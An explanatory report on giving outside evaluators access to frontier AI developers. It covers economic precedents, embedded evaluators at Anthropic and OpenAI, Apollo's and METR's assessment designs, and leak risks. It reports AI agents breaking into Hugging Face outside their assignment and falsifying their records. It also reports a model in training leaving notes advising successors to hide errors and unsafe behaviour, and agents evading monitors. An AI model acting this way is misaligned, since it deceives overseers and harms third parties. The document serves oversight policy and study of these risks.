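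Celera held intellectual property rights over the genes it had sequenced for up to two years. It sold access to its data, and companies had to negotiate terms to develop products from it. Each gene entered the public domain when the public project sequenced it again. Williams measured later scientific research and product development on these genes.

Using several statistical methods, the economist Heidi Williams found that Celera's rights over human gene sequences reduced later research and product development on those genes by about 20 to 30%. If a gene that had always been public would have led to 100 research papers, a Celera gene would have led to about 70 or 80. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended. A likely explanation is that early papers give other scientists something to build on, so a gene that starts with less research keeps attracting less.

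The estimate compares Celera's genes with a world in which the same genes had always been public. It does not show whether Celera's competition made the public project work faster, or whether a company would have sequenced the genes at all without being able to sell them. A developer could similarly argue that it might not build a frontier model if it had to share it immediately. That is a reason to let companies profit from a model, but profiting does not require keeping all evaluators away from it.

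A two-year restriction on a gene may do less harm than a three-month restriction on a model, because the gene will be the same when the restriction ends, while the developer may have replaced the model. But some findings carry over between models. If a researcher learns how to detect hidden behaviour in one model, the method may work on its successor, and the delay may matter little. The Celera result is therefore most relevant to research that depends on a particular model, such as finding out why it attacked a system outside its assignment. The 20 to 30% figure can't be applied to AI models, because it measures how much people built on a discovery, not how accurately they judged a risk.

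#### Confidential Census data

The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers use its confidential records on people and businesses at secure Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. The bureau opened these centres in different places over many years, so some economists had one nearby long before others did. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, used this gradual expansion to estimate how access affected research.

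A study of centres that provide access to confidential data found that the centres increased the use of such data and helped applied researchers publish more policy-relevant articles in leading journals. Nearby economists who never used the records also benefited, taking up topics related to a centre's findings and adopting similar methods.

A leading journal can publish a mistaken article, so the result is better evidence that access made research more influential than that it made research more accurate. Still, the staged openings make the comparison more convincing than a simple count of who published what, because researchers who obtain access to confidential data are often already successful and would probably have published more anyway.

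Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026), in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, found that use of the data is mostly limited to established researchers at prestigious institutions. Opening more centres evidently did not give everyone an equal chance of using them. A developer that invites more evaluators could likewise end up with a narrow group if it chooses people its staff already know.

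The spread of ideas to other economists depended on users being able to publish. Evaluators who need a developer's approval to publish may pass on very little, even if they learn a great deal. The Census Bureau restricts access to protect the people and businesses in its records, and has little reason to care whether an economist's result is flattering. A developer is protecting information about its own product. Its restrictions may be just as legitimate, but outsiders have more reason to ask whether it is also hiding something.

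Economists can repeat an analysis on the same Census records years later. Evaluators can do this with a model only if the developer saves the version they tested, along with its system prompt, tools and safeguards. Saving it costs little compared with training it, so developers could largely remove this difference.

### When competition makes work worse

Wider access can also make analysis worse. When several scientists work on the same problem, the first to finish gets most of the credit, so each has a reason to stop early. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied this in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

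In one model of scientific competition, a scientist decides whether to take on a project and how long to work on it. More time improves the result but increases the risk that someone else will publish first. The most promising projects in the model attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them the most and the quality of the work is lowest.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that after t weeks a project has reached a quality of 1 − e^(−t/4), where 1 is perfect. Each of n rivals has about a 5% chance each week of publishing first, and a scientist who comes second gets nothing. The expected reward for stopping at week t is

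e^(−0.05nt) × (1 − e^(−t/4)).

This is highest at t = 4 ln(1 + 5/n), where quality is 5/(5 + n). A scientist with one rival would work for 7.2 weeks and reach a quality of 0.83. With five rivals, the scientist would stop after 2.8 weeks at a quality of 0.50.

Hill and Stein tested their predictions on the Protein Data Bank, an archive that records objective measures of each structure's quality. Proteins that had looked more promising beforehand attracted more competition, and scientists finished their structures faster but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first. This suggests that the race caused much of the drop in quality, even if promising proteins are also harder to work on. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the poorer structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive began in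 1971.

This is evidence that some exclusivity can help, since a scientist who knew that nobody else could publish first would have more reason to finish the job properly. It is less clear that exclusivity is better overall. A rushed structure is available sooner, and other scientists may be able to use it despite its faults. Competing evaluators may also be useful because two reports on the same model can cover different dangers.

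The most important race in AI is between developers. A company that expects a rival to release a similar model next week has a reason to cut short both internal and outside testing. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, and excluding other evaluators would not have made OpenAI wait longer. The protein study is therefore better evidence for protecting testing time than for having only one tester.

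Evaluators may still race one another, particularly after a release, when anyone can test the model and the first striking result gets the attention. Exclusive access would reduce that pressure, but so would agreeing to publish on the same day. Coordinating publication is easier with AI than with proteins, because a developer can give everyone identical copies of the model at the same time. Each evaluator could also finish without seeing the others' conclusions, which would make any matching conclusions more informative.

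### Auditors chosen by the audited

An evaluator with enough access and time may still give a misleading report if the company can replace it with a friendlier one. Supporters of pooled funding for AI evaluators cite a pollution experiment in Gujarat, which tested what happens when companies can no longer choose their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment for two years with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

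Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit an annual audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

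The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly placed 233 under a new one, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
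- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the auditors' reported readings with the colleges' measurements. The first three rows cover all the pollutants and are calculated from the study's regression estimates. The last two cover soot and other fine particles.

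| Share of readings | Plant chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the legal limit, according to repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap between the two | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Particles just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particles just under the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

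Under the old system, about 44% of readings exceeded the legal limit. Auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as legal, which hid roughly two-thirds of the violations. They seem to have chosen figures just under the limit to avoid attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more violations at the plants the researchers assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest firms.

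Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to the result. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

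The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Plants far above the limit cut their pollution, but most stayed above it, and plants slightly over it did little. This matched how the regulator enforced the limit. It warned a plant of closure or had its utilities cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

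Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each part of the new system contributed, because they introduced the parts together. The accuracy bonus probably had some effect of its own, since reported pollution jumped when it began. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checked, and an auditor whom the plant could dismiss would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The result therefore gives only weak support for adopting a single part, such as a common fund.

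AI evaluators face an incentive close to that of the auditors in Gujarat, but the size of the effect is probably different. The Gujarat auditors often made up readings, and nobody has shown that METR, Apollo or similar groups have done this. The pressure on evaluators is more likely to affect what they agree to examine and how they word their conclusions. Repeating an evaluator's measurements would not reveal that it had left an awkward question out of its plan.

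Random assignment also needs evaluators who can replace one another. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, all certified to take the same measurements. AI has a few dozen evaluation organisations, but a group that specialises in biological weapons can't easily take over a study of whether a model hides its intentions. Assigning evaluators at random within each speciality would be more practical, though some specialities might have only two or three.

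Spot checks may be easier with AI. In Gujarat the typical repeat visit came ten days after the audit, and a plant's pollution could change in the meantime. An AI developer can preserve the version that an evaluator tested, so a second evaluator can repeat the test on the same model. Results would still vary by chance between runs, but the second evaluator could estimate that variation by running the test many times.

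The hardest problem is choosing what to repeat. Everyone agreed on how to measure pollution in Gujarat, and the law set a limit for each pollutant, but evaluators have no comparable measure of whether a model would deceive its developer. The plants also knew when their auditors were coming and could run more cleanly that day, while the colleges arrived without warning. A model that often recognises a test from its content is much harder to surprise, and repeating a test it recognises would only reproduce the misleading result.

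Finally, the plants cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down. Neither CAISI nor AISI can block a release, so a more truthful report on a model might change nothing unless the developer, its customers or the public acted on it.

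## Evaluators placed inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks, months or indefinitely, with some of the access its staff have. The pollution auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, visited three times a year, on days the plants knew about. Resident inspectors at US commercial nuclear plants are a close equivalent to embedded evaluators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept them there since the late 1970s, and its rules entitle them to the same access as regular plant employees. The inspectors work for the government, so a plant can't choose or dismiss them, and the commission can shut a plant down. It also moves inspectors to new sites after some years so that they don't get too close to the people they inspect.

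Embedded evaluators in AI have no such authority behind them, so the value of the arrangement depends on the terms they can negotiate.

### What someone inside can see

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows what an outside evaluator gets when a company is generous with access. OpenAI gave METR the model with and without safeguards, the model's raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's text before publication. Apart from the questionnaire, nearly all of the access concerned a single model that was almost ready for release.

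Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model can do harm while only the company is using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use and how staff respond to alarms. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't examine its earlier internal use or these practices.

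Training can produce evidence that visiting evaluators never see. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Someone testing the finished model might have caught it hiding an error, but would not have seen the notes.

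An evaluator inside the company can also ask questions as events unfold. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The outside investigators arrived a month after the attack, under terms that excluded OpenAI's response. An inside evaluator could have read the alert the day it was raised and asked why the test was still running, though they might not have noticed it among all the other alerts.

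The most obvious problem with embedding evaluators is the volume of material they have to review. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who objected that six people can't audit a frontier lab. They would spend most of their capacity keeping up with documents and would inevitably leave some unread. Krell pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures established over decades.

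Working closely with a company can also affect the evaluators' judgement. They eat lunch with the people they assess and have much more to lose than a visiting evaluator if the company ends the arrangement. A company can also cite its embedded evaluators whenever someone questions its safety, even if they have not examined the issue raised.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of agents could attack targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

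The essay proposed that democratic countries' AI companies agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Each company would first admit embedded evaluators, because otherwise nobody could check whether a rival had slowed down. Amodei wanted the evaluators to have "ongoing, employee-like access" and to check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies. Amodei wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

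Sam Altman replied that giving evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Neither he nor Anthropic's CEO defined employee-like access, which could mean anything from a new salesperson's access to that of the head of a training run.

The AI Evaluator Forum tried to settle the meaning six days later in its open letter. The signatories asked for the same access that a company gives senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including the same systems, data, tools and offices. The Forum also set conditions that neither chief executive had mentioned. It said companies should admit several organisations and encourage them to publish their disagreements with each other and with company staff. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board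 and privately to employees. Redactions should have a time limit and serve only to protect intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety. Companies should not sue or otherwise punish an evaluator for an unflattering finding, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such a dispute.

More than 200 researchers eventually signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which stood to gain from better terms. By signing, they also gave critics a standard to judge them by if they later accepted worse terms.

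On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Under its four layers, each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses both, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

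The Accord commits companies to much less than the September pledges do. It does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is one page long and does not specify how the outside reviews should work. A company could probably satisfy it by hiring a consultancy to read its documents for a few weeks.

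### Bargaining over the reports

In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". By 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. Both were also considering share offerings that could value them at a trillion dollars or more, which made those secrets more valuable and increased the financial harm a damaging report could do.

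The companies disputed this account in part. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only its usual right to redact confidential information, not approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Both replies are compatible with what Reuters reported, since a company that defines confidential information broadly can remove most of a report's evidence without rejecting the report.

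The talks with Anthropic had progressed by 8 October, according to one of Reuters' sources, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. Reuters reports that they have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. This is close to what the Forum's letter had asked for. The METR staff still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

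Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This encouragement matters because employees who aren't sure what they may share will usually say nothing.

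Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as its computing use and training methods, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes evaluators as a way around this, because they can see the secret evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions. The public then has to rely on the evaluator's judgement, as it did with METR's November report.

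### Apollo's design: testing stated claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify them and publicly report the results. Apollo adapted much of this from auditing in other high-stakes industries and calls it a minimal starting point. It warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on what the company decides to build.

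The design's main advantage is that the company has to commit to specific claims before the evaluators look. For example, a single log entry can disprove the claim that none of its models has ever tried to disable a monitor, whereas no discovery can contradict a statement that the company takes deception seriously.

A day later, Apollo Research proposed four claims about scheming, its speciality, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). The paper limits scheming to attempts by a model to subvert the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. Under the proposal, a developer must be able to make all four claims with confidence to continue safely. The table pairs each claim with a discovery that would refute it and with evidence that OpenAI later agreed to show Apollo.

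| Claim | A discovery that would refute it | Evidence from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A training task on which models scored higher by tampering with a monitor | Training data, code, rewards, and records of changes made during training |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | A realistic test in which the model subverts its controls | Test results, released and unreleased models, and checkpoints Apollo can query |
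| No model attempted subversion during internal use | One real attempt in the company's records | Monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| The company would detect subversive reasoning | A model that subverts its controls while its written reasoning looks innocent | Reasoning from training runs, and the monitors themselves |

The claim about internal use is the hardest to confirm, because no search can prove that internal agents never attempt subversion, though finding one attempt would disprove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators read 10,000 randomly chosen records of these agents and find no attempts. If a share p of all records contains attempts, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^10,000. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3 in 10,000, so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. In a company with ten million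 such records, up to about 3,000 could still contain attempts.

The bound assumes that the evaluators recognise every attempt they read. If the agents' reasoning reveals only half of the attempts, the bound rises to 6,000. The claim about internal use therefore depends on the claim about detection, which has become harder to defend as models such as GPT-6 Astra have got better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Evaluators can save time by starting with behaviour the company's monitors have flagged, but they will then find only what the monitors can detect.

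Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from evaluation results about situations other than the ones tested. A model could pass all of Apollo's scenarios and still misbehave in an unusual internal job that nobody thought to simulate. Access to records of real internal use helps because evaluators can build scenarios from work the agents actually do.

Apollo's definition of scheming is also narrow. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how a scorer worked, that was not in itself an attack on the mechanisms that kept them under control, though falsifying their own records probably was. A company could truthfully make all four claims while its agents attacked other people's computers. Apollo's design can cover such attacks, but only if someone thinks of a claim about them and the developer adds it.

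### METR's design: alignment, control and pace

On 14 October, METR published a proposal for assessing the risk that people lose control of a developer's AI. It divides the assessment into alignment, control, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The developer does not have to claim anything beforehand.

To assess alignment, METR would analyse the company's internal incidents and ask whether training might be suppressing evidence of something worse. Fewer incidents could mean that a model behaves better or, as METR warned about successors to GPT-5.6 Sol, that it has learned to avoid detection. To tell which, an evaluator would want to compare checkpoints from before and after the company penalised the behaviour, and perhaps repeat part of the training without the penalties. This is why, as Mother Jones reports, METR wants experimenters to have about as much access to the company's code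 and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, as an employee who studies the same questions.

To assess control, METR asks whether the company's agents could cause serious harm undetected. An evaluator can investigate this without knowing whether the agents would try to, by acting as a hostile agent and attempting to get past the monitors. A company with good monitors can tolerate more doubt about whether its models would attempt harm.

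The faster research moves, the sooner the other findings go out of date. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's capabilities were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate. At that speed, six months between assessments cover as much progress as eleven months did before, and an annual audit, which is normal in finance, would cover nearly two years' worth.

METR's approach suits broad questions better than Apollo's because it starts from what happened, whether or not anyone foresaw it. But its answers will usually be estimates with wide ranges, which a company can dismiss more easily than proof that one of its claims is false. METR also asked for private interviews with staff, quick publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Without private interviews, an employee who disagrees with the official account of an incident would have to say so in front of a manager.

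### The agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi quotes the announcement at length, along with Apollo's account of its terms. In September, before the agreement with METR, Anthropic had named Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator.

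| Evaluator and host | Time and people | What the evaluator sees or tests | Conversations with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; Anthropic pledged ongoing access | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk assessors see them, without customer data, privileged material or model design | Anthropic encourages staff to talk as they would to colleagues | No approval needed; METR can publicly dispute narrow redactions |
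| Faculty at Anthropic | Terms unsettled when Anthropic announced the work | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, whether models behave as intended | Unsettled at the announcement | Fewer rights than METR |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | OpenAI chooses; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
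| METR at OpenAI | One training run first; a second assessment awaits agreement on scope | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Researchers and engineers responsible for the work | OpenAI can redact confidential information; METR can disclose major redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, selected models, safety documents | Researchers OpenAI has approved | No public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
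| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers working at OpenAI | Models' internal workings, including during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers, its main audience | Will publish findings as the work progresses |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets evaluators talk to the company's staff but limits what they can repeat. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had stopped working for a week in August, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo established it independently, perhaps from a gap in the logs. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn what the engineer said.

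OpenAI can also withhold data from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because it looks bad. That promise is useful but hard to enforce, because a record of misbehaviour in training will nearly always contain details of how OpenAI trains its models.

OpenAI's agreement with METR covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR had proposed a broad survey, beginning with the company's incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. In the same week, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and said that the Hugging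 Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. The agreed first phase does not assign METR to review the other 79 incidents.

Goodfire's job is the least like an evaluation. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This may do more for safety than any of the reports, but a company that helps train a model should not also evaluate it. Citing The Information, thezvi writes that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

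Faculty has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic pays for its work directly, and Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The Forum's letter, published the same month as Faculty's appointment, asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. Accenture's role in selling Claude makes that trust harder to earn.

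#### Measured against the pledge

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised. METR works from Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the relevant staff, and can publish on risks, incidents and practices, which covers the three jobs in the essay. Its access excludes model design, which is a real gap for anyone trying to determine why a model behaves as it does, though most employees of a developer presumably can't see everything either. Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement. The pledge holds only for six people from METR, because Anthropic's other evaluators have much weaker rights. SecureBio needs permission to publish, and Faculty's rights are more limited than METR's.

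OpenAI's agreements fall well short of employee-like access. They are short pilots with agreed scopes, and the evaluators cannot see Slack, where much of a company's informal discussion happens. OpenAI approves the members of several outside teams and chooses many of the people they can interview. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, also objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each evaluator. thezvi noted that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Amodei had listed first. Transluce's follow-up in 2027 would come closest, because OpenAI intends to show it how test results affect release decisions.

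OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, and they go further than the Accord requires. They also allow much deeper work than earlier visits did. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will put in about 500 working days between them, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident on site. They will see rewards and reasoning from training, which OpenAI did not show to the evaluators who tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. The terms OpenAI offers when the four months end will be a reasonable test of whether broader rights will follow.

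Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators and has since proposed that the law require them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was negotiating with evaluators, it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. All three had publicly expressed alarm about the direction of AI development.

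Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property and called the grounds a pretext.

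OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. Its spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that an investigation had confirmed they mishandled information "outside established company procedures". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but did not say what else had happened.

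Outsiders can't settle this dispute. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without exposing the secrets at issue, and a company that shares its training methods with evaluators needs staff to respect the limits. But OpenAI could easily give the three researchers a written account of what it believes they did wrong, and Balesni has publicly invited it to do so.

The three fired employees wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October, urging it to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor models and protect open discussion between its own safety staff and external ones. They said the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Whoever is right about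 the dismissals, an employee whom Apollo asks for an interview now knows that the company's main contact with METR lost his job, by his account, over what he said to METR. A written list of what staff may tell each evaluator would protect the staff, and would protect OpenAI's secrets better than a general warning.

All three criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and said the terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. Balesni wrote that in his last week he saw evaluators bargaining for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access. He said nobody had a good answer. The researchers have a personal grievance against OpenAI, but their description of the terms matches what OpenAI and Apollo published.

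### What evaluators have found from inside

METR had tried parts of its design before the new agreements. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, and METR reported in October that they had also found several new weaknesses.

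These results weaken the objection that six people can't audit a frontier lab. One or two people with inside access and a narrow task found flaws in the systems each company relies on to monitor its own agents. They didn't have to read everything, because one working attack is enough to show that a monitor fails. Small teams are much less suited to showing that a monitor is reliable in general. If the two evaluators at OpenAI had found nothing, readers would have learned little about whether a more patient attacker or a more capable model could get through.

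In its August-to-October assessment, METR estimated the pace of Anthropic's progress. According to ETV Bharat, METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but that by default the pace could increase further. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the company's redactions, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

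McCandlish also said that this work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The heavy redactions in the November report therefore do not show how Anthropic will treat reports by the six METR staff now in its offices. METR is also investigating the incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A report on those incidents would test the new terms more severely, because it would concern Anthropic's own mistakes.

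## Protecting secrets while widening access

The six METR staff at Anthropic can't see how its models are designed, and OpenAI can withhold data from Apollo if sharing it would create a security risk. Whether companies could safely relax these limits depends on which secrets each kind of access exposes and how well other safeguards would contain a leak.

### What could leak

Developers most fear losing control of a model's weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the company and train it not to refuse requests. Giving outside researchers access has led to a leak at least once. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers without restricting what they could do with the files, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz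 and Cuthbert, 2026) recounts this case among others. A rival without the weights can still copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this.

Someone who learns a company's training methods could build a similar model without copying anything. Evaluators who work in a company's offices will remember some of what they see and may later take a job at a rival. Evaluators also produce a list of the model's weaknesses, which is itself sensitive because it would be useful to attackers.

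Leaks can hurt the public, the company or both:

| What leaks | Harm to the public | Harm to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone can run the model without safeguards | Rivals get its product for nothing |
| Training methods | Less careful developers may catch up faster | It loses its lead |
| A working jailbreak | People can misuse the model until the company fixes it | Embarrassment and the cost of a fix |
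| Records of misbehaviour | Little, unless they show how to repeat an attack | Lost customers, lawsuits, a lower share price |

Redacting a jailbreak protects the public, usually only until the company has a fix, so delaying publication would work as well as a permanent redaction. Redacting a record of misbehaviour mostly protects the company. Redactions of training methods are harder to judge because they protect both. Companies could label each redaction as protecting the public, the company or both, and let the evaluator say whether the label is fair. Readers would then know the reason for each redaction without seeing the redacted material.

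### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, and published it in May 2026 after consulting 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators and the security industry. Google paid for the project. The paper covers private evaluators of closed models and leaves out government testers.

The paper lists seven threats. Four are attacks on a model or its secrets: theft, reconstruction (learning enough about the methods to build something similar), manipulation (altering the model, for example by planting a backdoor) and jailbreaks. The other three are accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after a project ends. Weaponisation, meaning the use of a model to do real harm, is a possible outcome of these threats.

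The matrix rates how much each kind of access would help with each threat. "High" means an attack would be much harder without the access, "medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. A dash means the combination doesn't apply.

| Access | Theft | Recon-struction | Manipu-lation | Jailbreak | Weapon-isation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Persistent access |
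|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
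| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

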